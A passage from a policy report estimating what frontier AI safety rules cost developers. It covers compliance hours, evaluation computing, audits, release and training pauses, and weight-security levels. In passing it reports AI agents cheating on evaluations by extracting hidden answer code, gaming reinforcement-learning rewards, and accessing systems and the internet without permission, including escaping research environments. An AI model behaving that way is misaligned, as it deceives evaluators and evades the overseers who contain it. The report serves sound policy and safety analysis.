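| Early RAISE text, first year, lowest | 1,070 | $108,000 | $535,000 | 0.11% |
| Early RAISE text, first year, highest | 2,810 | $283,000 | $1.4 million | 0.28% |
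| Early RAISE text, later years, highest | 1,600 | $161,000 | $800,000 | 0.16% |

Even the highest estimate, at the higher wage, is less than 0.3% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full duties. But the estimates count staff hours and leave out auditors' fees and the computing power used for tests.

The language models' estimates may also be too low. The Future Society assumed that evaluating one model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take five people more than five months, or about 4,400 hours for that duty alone. The language models' highest estimate for complying with the entire RAISE Act was 2,810 hours. The two calculations cover different laws, but the comparison is a reason not to treat 2,810 hours as an upper limit.

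Rinehart's results only partly support his conclusion from the Commerce and California exercises that officials systematically underestimate the cost of compliance. For the Commerce proposal, one of the three estimates was below the official figure, one was 14% above it, and only Claude's was far higher. For California's rule on automated decisions, ChatGPT's first-year range of 80 to 300 hours was below the official upper figure of 360, but the models' estimates for later years were consistently higher than the official ones. In his article on the RAISE Act, Rinehart described the earlier results more mildly, as often similar to the official baseline but with higher continuing costs.

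A deeper problem with using the answers as evidence is that no language model has ever filled in a quarterly report for BIS. A model can draw on what people have written about compliance, including official estimates and complaints from industry, but those sources don't show how long a new form takes. The three models also learned from much of the same text, so their answers are less independent than those of three companies would be. Nothing in the exercise shows whether 280 hours or 1,140 is closer to the truth.

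Rinehart was inspired by a study that used language models to simulate 1,052 real people. The researchers interviewed those people first, then checked how well the simulations matched them. Rinehart had no interviews with compliance officers and no record of actual hours to check the models' answers against. A fairer test would ask the models about an older rule whose real cost is known, preferably one they had not read about. Rinehart's headline conclusion describes the models' answers less accurately than his own caveats that all the estimates are "heroic" and the answers are not definitive.

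Separately, his dollar totals for California are about nine times too high. On the official figures, the risk assessments cost $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million a year afterwards, or between $0.5 billion and $0.8 billion over ten years before discounting. Rinehart gives $4.4 billion to $7 billion. His totals for the rule on automated decisions are too high by the same factor. At his 2% discount rate, ten years of a constant annual cost add up to roughly nine times one year's cost, so he seems to have multiplied a sum that already covered ten years. The mistake affects the dollar totals he presents as a warning about AI regulation, but not his estimates of hours.

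### How accurate official forecasts are

Rinehart has better evidence for his claim that official estimates of paperwork are unreliable. He cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that 76 of the 200 estimates it reviewed, like the one from BIS, did not convert hours into dollars. Agencies often relied on the judgment of individual analysts, and their internal reviews missed large errors.

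One of those estimates was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Even at the clerical wage in California's assessment, 12 million hours would cost over $310 million, so the overestimate was the larger mistake. GAO's findings are a good reason to distrust the figure of 333 hours, but not to assume that the true number is higher.

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared regulators' cost forecasts with the actual costs of 28 rules, many of them on pollution and workplace safety. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for 3.

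The study gives no strong reason to adjust the BIS figure up or down. Many of the errors arose because regulators misjudged how much a rule would achieve, such as how much pollution it would remove. A rule that removes less pollution than expected also tends to have a lower total cost. For rules from the American environmental and workplace-safety agencies, estimates of the cost per unit were often about right, and those that were wrong were too low about as often as too high. For a reporting duty on a handful of companies, the hours per company are more like a unit cost than a total cost.

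Because such estimates are so uncertain, it is more useful to ask how far too low they would have to be for the cost to matter. One percent of Anthropic's annual spending on research computing, at the rate of early 2026, is about $119 million. At $500 an hour, that would pay for 238,000 hours of compliance work, or about 120 people working full time. For compliance to take that many hours, BIS's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 700, and the highest of the language models' estimates for the RAISE Act by a factor of about 85.

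## What testing and auditing cost in money

Besides staff time, developers pay for computing power, outside experts, volunteers for human trials and, in Illinois from 2028, auditors. Most of these have a known price or wage, so the cost of testing a frontier model can be added up.

### Computing

In an automated evaluation, a model works through a set of tasks and a program usually scores the results. The computing cost is

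cost = tasks × runs per task × cost per run

where the cost of a run is the price of the tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and writes, plus the rent of any machines it uses.

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects evaluation prices up to April 2026. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 a run and $4,400 a model.

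Running each task once isn't very informative, because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time. On one customer-service benchmark, a model's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the model had to succeed in all eight runs. Running every task eight times would raise the leaderboard's bill to $320,000, or about $36,000 a model.

Harder benchmarks cost more to run. One pass through MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, costs about $5,500. One pass through PaperBench, in which a model must replicate twenty research papers, costs about $9,500 including grading, and eight passes cost more than $75,000.

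Some of these figures come from older models, and the software that connects a model to its tools can change the cost tenfold. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and got 40% of the tasks right, while another cost $171 and got 42%.

Outside organisations have budgets of a similar size. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that runs benchmarks on many companies' models, lists a $600,000 grant for its compute budget in July 2026. The grant may also pay for other research.

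### Longer tasks

Testing gets more expensive as models improve, because evaluators need tasks that the best models still fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains the problem using METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so its estimated time horizon of 12 hours came with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

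The problem had worsened by June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same software. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Someone also has to work out which runs involved cheating, which adds labour to a test that was supposed to be automatic.

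The cost of longer tasks can be worked out from MLE-Bench, where each attempt lasts 24 hours. According to Hugging Face, OpenAI's o1-preview read 127.5 million tokens and wrote 15 million in one pass. At the list price of Claude Opus 4.1, $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, the tokens would cost

127.5 × $15 + 15 × $75 ≈ $3,040

The 75 attempts also need 1,800 hours on a graphics chip, which cost $2,700 at $1.50 an hour. That brings the total to $5,740, or about $77 per attempt.

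METR's suite from January 2026 had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). At $77 a run, eight runs of each long task would cost about $19,000. But METR has since given models much larger budgets. In an experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model, it let each run spend up to $10,000, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports. If all 31 tasks used that much, the bill would be

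31 × 8 × $10,000 = $2.48 million

or 130 times as much for the same number of tasks.

Evaluators can't easily avoid these costs by running fewer tasks. Hugging Face reports that researchers cut the cost of older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 while preserving the ranking of models. For tasks in which a model takes many steps, the cost falls by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. There is no general shortcut for tasks in which a model must train another model.

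Long tasks also need human baselines, meaning measurements of how long skilled people take. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. In the training experiment it valued human labour at $150 an hour. At that rate, paying three people to attempt each of 31 tasks would cost:

- $112,000 if a task takes 8 hours
- $558,000 if it takes 40 hours
- $2.2 million if it takes 160 hours

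An evaluator pays for a baseline once and can use it for many models, but it doesn't stay useful for long. Time horizons have been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If that continues, keeping up for a year will require tasks eight times as long.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that no program can score, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's own researchers graded the results and found none useful. Tasks like this take up the time of the people who are hardest to hire.

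### Specialists and human trials

Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* says METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. The highest salary it paid directly in 2024 was $243,560, according to its tax filing on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. METR's total expenses that year were $8.2 million (Alexander had guessed $5 million), about twice its wage bill, so this report doubles the top advertised salary to cover overheads. That gives roughly $1 million a year for a senior evaluator, the rate used below for outside specialists.

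In *red-teaming*, experts try to make a model or its safeguards fail. METR's website lists two examples with known amounts of labour. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and later one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. At $1 million a year per employee, the labour cost about $58,000 for the first exercise and $115,000 for the second. Experts in biology or chemistry may charge by the day, and The Future Society assumed a daily rate of $3,000.

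In a human uplift trial, researchers give one group the model and another group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. They then compare how many people in each group complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task.

The cost depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is about

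*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' success rates. Detecting a rise from 20% to 40% takes about 80 people per group, or 160 in all. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 290 per group, or 580.

If participants earn $50 an hour, and recruitment, supervision and grading add another $50 an hour for each participant, the smaller trial would cost $320,000 at 20 hours a person and the larger one $2.3 million at 40 hours a person. Work in a real laboratory would cost more.

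### Outside evaluators

By late November 2026, METR had published eight evaluations, reviews or red-teaming exercises on particular developers that year. It had also investigated the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A tenth project, the Frontier Risk Report, covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the Frontier Risk Report drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Only two of the ten projects evaluated a single model around the time of its release.

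If METR's 35 employees earn $350,000 on average and overheads double that, METR spends $24.5 million a year, or $2.45 million per project. This overstates the labour cost of an assessment, because METR also does general research. But it leaves out the cost of some computing. METR accepts no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them, according to its "About METR" page. An evaluator without free tokens would have to pay for that computing.

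METR is growing quickly and received about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said its problem was finding talent rather than money.

### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means following its own safety framework. An auditor would look for evidence that the developer ran the assessments it promised, applied its safeguards, protected its model weights as described and reported incidents on time.

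The closest precedent is METR's review of the automated research part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR had 11 weeks inside the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, computing and unreleased models and interviewed staff.

A legal audit would cover more subjects but ask easier questions. METR had to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, whereas an auditor can often check a promise against a record. If a team of four needed the same 11 weeks, its labour would cost

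4 × 11/52 × $1 million ≈ $0.85 million

If the developer's own staff spent as much time answering questions and finding documents, the total would be about $1.7 million.

The policy researcher Miles Brundage suggested a lighter audit in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Outside assessors could join a company as "employees for a week" every few months and report whether it was complying. Three people doing this four times a year would cost about $230,000, plus the company's staff time.

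Auditing eight companies a year, with four auditors spending 11 weeks on each, would take 352 weeks of work, or about eight people working full time. That equals more than a fifth of METR's staff, and METR already struggles to hire. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers and let those bodies compete on cost and other factors. Competition could lower the price eventually, but at first the new bodies would hire from the same small pool of auditors.

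Even if a shortage of auditors doubled their pay, the four-person audit would cost only $0.85 million more. The larger loss might be to safety, because the weeks people spend checking paperwork for Illinois are weeks they can't spend testing models.

Protecting confidential information also adds costs. To avoid helping rivals, Anthropic used its right to redact such information from METR's review and removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Auditors who hold developers' secrets also become targets for attackers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

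The price of an audit consists mostly of wages, so a shortage of auditors will probably affect it more than limits on access will. Those limits are more likely to affect how much the auditor can find out and how much the public can check.

### Low, middle and high totals

The table combines these costs for a developer that releases five frontier models a year. The low column covers close to the least a company could do under the state laws: one cheap set of automated evaluations, a month of one person's time per model, an employee for the paperwork and a light audit. The EU's adversarial testing would add to that cost.

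The middle column represents the kind of programme that leading developers choose to run. The high column adds very long tasks, large human trials and scarce auditors. Developers rarely publish their testing budgets, so both columns are estimates.

| $ million | Low | Middle | High | Observed or published inputs | Assumed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Per model** | | | | | |
| Computing | 0.04 | 0.28 | 2.52 | Leaderboard prices; 31 long tasks; $10,000 limit per run (high) | Eight runs per task; $1,000 per long run (middle); every run reaches the limit (high) |
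| Developer's testing staff | 0.04 | 0.69 | 5.00 | None | One person for a month at $500,000 a year; The Future Society's five people for over five months; ten people for six months at $1 million a year |
| Expert red-teaming | 0 | 0.30 | 1.50 | None | $3,000 a day; 100 or 500 days |
| Human trials | 0 | 0.32 | 2.32 | None | Pay, hours and size of effect |
| Outside evaluator | 0 | 0.46 | 2.45 | METR's top advertised salary, staff numbers and projects | Four people for six weeks (middle); average salary of $350,000 (high); overheads |
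| **Total per model** | **0.08** | **2.05** | **13.79** | | |
| **Per year** | | | | | |
| Five models | 0.40 | 10.25 | 68.95 | | Number of models |
| Compliance staff | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | None | One person or three at $500,000 each; three at $1 million each (high) |
| Human baselines | 0 | 0.56 | 2.23 | 31 long tasks | $150 an hour; three people per task; 40 or 160 hours |
| Audit | 0.46 | 1.69 | 5.08 | 11 weeks; top advertised salary | Team of three, four or eight; overheads; developer's time; doubled auditor pay (high) |
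| **Total per year** | **1.4** | **14.0** | **79.3** | | |

The figure of three compliance staff comes from Brundage. He thought a company already taking reasonable safety measures would need no more than one extra programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer to meet almost all of the European draft code's duties for the riskiest models. He made an exception for a target that tied engineering hours on certain safety tests to 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest other project. He warned that meeting this target could mean nearly doubling the engineering staff, so one badly chosen target could cost more than everything in the table.

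Only the low column approximates what the state laws require a developer to spend. It totals about $0.9 million a year before the Illinois audit begins in 2028. The middle total is a little over half of Alexander's $25 million, and the high total is about three times as much. Even the high total is 0.7% of Anthropic's annual spending on research computing at its early 2026 rate.

The cost of a long run could grow faster than any other input. If tasks became long enough to use $100,000 of computing a run, computing alone would cost about $124 million a year for five models. The high estimate of the total would rise to $191 million, or 1.6% of Anthropic's spending on research computing. A developer testing its own model would pay less, because list prices include a margin. In the first half of 2026, serving customers cost Anthropic only about 15% of its revenue.

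## How long testing and safety pauses have held models back

Four weeks of tests can delay a model's release by four weeks or not at all, depending on how long the developer needs to finish other work, such as building safeguards against misuse, securing enough computers to serve customers, and writing documentation. Project managers call the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another the *critical path*. Testing delays a release only when it is on that path, meaning that the other work needed for release is finished before the tests are.

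Suppose that training ends in week 0, the other preparations take six weeks and the tests take four. If the tests start *s* weeks after training ends, the delay they cause, in weeks, is

delay = max(0, *s* + 4 − 6)

| Tests start | Tests end | Other preparations end | Release | Delay caused by tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 6 | None |
| Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 6 | Week 8 | 2 weeks |
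| Week 6 | Week 10 | Week 6 | Week 10 | 4 weeks |

Some safety tests start late because they require the finished product. A developer can check a partly trained model for dangerous knowledge, but testers can't try to get past its misuse filters until engineers have built them.

A failed test can also delay a release. If testing starts in week 0 and the model fails in week 4, three weeks of repairs and a one-week retest push the release to week 8. Most of the added time is spent fixing the model.

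### Testing periods before release

GPT-4 had the longest well-known testing period. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent more than six months after training making the model safer and better aligned. That work included further training, so testing alone took less than six months.

By 2025 some testing periods were far shorter. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to evaluate o3, one of its reasoning models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some of that model's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations faster. Both can be true, because automation speeds up running the tests, but experts may still need weeks to work out the right questions to ask.

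The dates are best documented for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of 2026. The company decided on 7 August that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety framework, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model on 3 September, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports. The release came 27 days after the August decision.

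OpenAI spent some of that time on testing. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so its staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system. During the same weeks, OpenAI was strengthening Astra's safeguards and monitoring. The company says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for this work, but doesn't say how much of the delay was for testing and how much was for strengthening safeguards and monitoring.

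Anthropic delayed Mythos for longer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company held the model back for four months for safety, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter critical of the company, dates the delay from February to June. But Anthropic was still training an early version, Mythos Preview, in February, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The four months therefore probably include some preparation that any new model would have needed.

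| Model | Interval | Length | What was testing | What was other preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022 to March 2023 | More than 6 months | Expert attacks and evaluations | Further training for safety |
| OpenAI o3 | Spring 2025 | Under a week for some testers | All of it | Outside this figure |
| Claude Mythos | February to June 2026 | 4 months | Share unknown | Some training; company-wide security work from April |
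| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September 2026 | 27 days | Cyber benchmarks, expert assessments | Safeguards, monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Halted 28 September 2026 | Unknown | Share unknown | Work on unauthorized behaviour |

The last row covers an OpenAI release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI halted the rollout after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and that it wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour.

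Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. The newsletter Tech Trenches describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until the software that detects misuse improves. But the company has kept updating its Mythos and Fable models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Tech Trenches dates the latest versions to 9 November.

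### Late releases in Europe

The clearest cases of law delaying an AI product come from European privacy rules. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission had asked for more information about how Bard handled personal data. In June 2024, Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant when the same regulator objected to its plan to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta began releasing the assistant there in March 2025.

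Those delays lasted almost four months and about nine months, longer than most of the safety delays above, and neither came from a rule about catastrophic risk. They kept Europeans from using the products, but Google's and Meta's engineers in America could keep improving them, though Meta temporarily lost the use of some training data.

The EU's AI Act could also delay releases in Europe, because its duties apply to models offered on the European market. A developer that needs longer to meet them can release its model elsewhere first. It would lose European revenue in the meantime, but its next model would not necessarily be delayed. Companies also stagger launches for commercial reasons, so a late European launch is weak evidence that the law caused the delay unless the company says it did.

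### The pauses of 2026

The largest observed delays to development came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work. Most stoppages involved *reinforcement learning* (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The stoppages that summer and in September followed incidents in which models accessed computer systems or the internet without permission.

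| Developer | What stopped | Length | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL tasks and rewards | About a month from April | After a rebuild and new checks |
| OpenAI | RL on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | By 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Between 10 days and about five and a half weeks | 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Mostly by 31 August |
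| OpenAI | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days from 20 September | 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks from November | Planned for January 2027 |

OpenAI first responded to the July incident by stopping its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through its projects one at a time. On 18 August, a significant number of projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Safety and alignment research moved first, so work on capabilities probably waited longest. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

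OpenAI did not say when it paused its largest run. The run was still on hold on 18 August and restarted on 28 August, so the hold lasted at least ten days. If it began when OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, it lasted about five and a half weeks. Some smaller experimental runs had not resumed by 1 September.

The September pause was shorter but covered more. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to both the Tribune and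 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This pause and the two-week pause in the summer halted RL on OpenAI's leading models for a total of 25 days.

Anthropic's pauses were more selective. During the April freeze, engineers could not change the tasks and rewards used in RL, but training continued. The company had been producing these tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as being broken or letting a model cheat, and put them back only after repairs. In the summer it paused RL in the riskier environments while it built a monitor that could intervene in real time. Most RL was running again by 31 August, though some environments still needed a manual review or an improved monitor.

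The delay to Anthropic's next model is the longest of these pauses with a stated minimum length, and no incident caused it. Amodei says the company moved the start of *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by then. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), an earlier report on the company's share prospectus, describes a delay of more than a month for the same security reasons. Tech Trenches treats the two as one delay, and counting both would exaggerate the total.

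### Release delay and development delay

Research can continue during a four-month release delay because the developer's engineers can use the finished model to write code, run experiments and produce training data. The developer does lose revenue, and if the loss is large enough, it may later be able to afford less computing. Amodei calls his company's delays "costly".

Restricting internal use of models slows research, and Anthropic has imposed some restrictions too. It postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company is also trying out a 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, staff may not use the model for research aimed at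 making future models more capable, but safety and security work may continue.

Even this wait costs less than 14 days of progress, because researchers still have the previous model. Suppose that the new one would make their work 20% faster. In 14 days with the old model they do what would have taken

14 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 11.7 days

with the new one, so they lose 2.3 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven. The cost of such a wait therefore grows as AI does more of the research.

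A delay to pretraining affects development more directly, but a six-week delay may still set progress back by less than six weeks. Anthropic is continuing small-scale research during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computing power for their later training. If so, pretraining wasn't yet holding up development, and the delay lost Anthropic little time.

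Outsiders can't verify whether Anthropic delayed training. The newsletter Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It still argues that Anthropic changed its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Other evidence suggests that safety work does slow model development. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and is moving more than 100 others. Those people would otherwise have been making models more capable or cheaper to run, and their absence could slow that work for longer than six weeks.

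A pause of any given length also gives up more improvement when progress is faster. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a six-week pause gives up as much improvement as a twelve-week pause would have in 2025.

Some measures slow development without stopping it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes computing equal to roughly 20% of the model use it watches. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves

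1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 83%

of the previous capacity for the monitored work. Over a year, the missing 17% amounts to two months of that work, four times as much as a two-week halt would take away. This is an upper estimate of the effect on OpenAI as a whole, because the company does not monitor all its computing in this way and can buy more chips. But it suggests that a permanent safeguard could cost more than the pause during which engineers installed it.

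### What caused the delays

No statute ordered any of the 2026 pauses. They resulted from safety failures and developers' own standards, so they don't measure the delay caused by complying with a law. OpenAI cited its own safety framework as the reason for Astra's stronger safeguards. Anthropic attributed its summer pauses to the incidents and its pretraining delay to a higher standard it had set itself.

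The state laws may have played an indirect part. California can fine companies for broken commitments, so OpenAI had a legal reason to follow its own framework as well as a practical one. Outsiders can't tell how much this mattered, because a company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers has strong reasons to stop and fix the problem even if no law requires it.

The pauses are more useful for estimating the effect of stricter rules. If a regulator could halt training until a developer repaired a serious fault, the delay might resemble OpenAI's pauses, which lasted 11 days in one case and two weeks or more in another. Such an order would add almost no delay for a developer that would have stopped anyway, but it would account for the whole delay for one that would have continued.

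The length of a pause would also depend on how much security work the developer had put off. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. A developer that had already isolated its research systems would need less time. OpenAI did some of this work in August, including cutting risky projects off from the internet and removing vulnerable shared services. It could have done much of it earlier, while training continued.

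### Whether rivals gained ground

Amodei wrote in October that by holding back Mythos, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. He has an interest in presenting Anthropic as willing to make sacrifices, but he was also admitting a commercial loss shortly before the company sold shares to the public. The claim is plausible for the products customers could buy. Anthropic's research may not have fallen behind by as much, since a company can still use its own model while holding back general release.

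Google kept releasing models while Anthropic waited. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's latest essay, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. These releases show competition at the frontier, but not that the pauses helped Google, which must have begun work on the models before Anthropic's November delay. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training at about the same time in the summer, which limited how much either could gain on the other.

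Investors did not treat the pretraining delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason.

There is even less evidence on whether Chinese developers gained ground. After the summer's pauses, Amodei still put American companies "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models". That range is six months wide, so it could not show a change of two or three weeks. Any ground a Chinese developer gained in August would show only when it released a model trained since then, and better chips, new methods or distillation (training on the outputs of American models) could also explain the improvement.

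## Engineering estimates for protecting model weights from states

Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run partly to better protect its model weights. The cost of such work depends mostly on whom the developer wants to keep out. Ordinary passwords and promptly installed software updates will stop an amateur, but stopping a foreign intelligence service may require a different kind of building, where researchers would probably work more slowly.

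### Five levels of attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, defines five security levels based on interviews with 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies. Each level should probably stop the attacker listed beside it in the table and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attacker | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
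| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Good industry practice everywhere; copies of the weights on only a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Access to the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, of which the top nations can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage for the weights; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
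| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the last of these attackers as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything publicly known, who spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation. They can also use a state's infrastructure and the access to other people's systems that it has built up over decades. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant, reportedly cost around $1 billion (Brundage, *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*).

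Frontier developers appear to be well short of SL5. Thiergart (2025) guessed in a May talk, *Security*, that most were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She leads the SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the standard. The director of Palisade Research, who used to work on security at Anthropic, made much the same guess in February 2024 in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers an investigation that also found that neither data centres nor developers could stop a state from stealing weights.

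These are outsiders' judgments, and the first two are old for this field. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence. In September, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet from its research environments. SL5 requires a research network with no outside connection, so OpenAI cannot have been at that level at the time.

No law requires developers to protect model weights against foreign governments. Neither the American state laws nor the EU's AI Act specifies which attackers a developer must withstand, so a company could comply with California's law while protecting its weights only against criminals. Federal guidance is also at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the government's standards agency, analyses the gaps and makes basic recommendations. Developers would face the large costs of SL5 only if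 a stricter law required it or they chose to adopt it.

### What SL5 would take

The Task Force's standard lists 43 controls, or individual security requirements, but the list is incomplete. The group wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, so it began with what takes years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. A developer would also need most of the controls that already apply to high-security government systems.

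Model development, training and internal use would all move to a network with no outside link. Everyone using it would work in a *red zone*, a space that meets the American government's construction standard for handling its most sensitive intelligence. Red zones are shielded to keep radio signals from escaping. They have no wireless devices, cameras or microphones, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. A developer could keep an office in San Francisco if it met the same standard and connected to the network through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

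The weights would sit in a further enclosure, a *weight enclave*, which would have to fit inside a single facility. Only code the developer had tested and cryptographically signed could run there, so researchers could not write and run code interactively next to the weights. A company training one model across several sites would have to carry large files between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make such training infeasible and list it as an open question.

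The last defence is a narrow exit. Hardware would cap the number of bytes that can leave the enclave each second, so that a thief who had beaten every other control would still need a long time to copy the model:

time = size of the weights ÷ outbound limit

The model's legitimate output has to leave by the same exit. For example, a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, and an AI agent using it might write 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token.

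| Outbound limit | Time to copy the weights | Agents it can serve at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 50 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 500 |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 5,000 |

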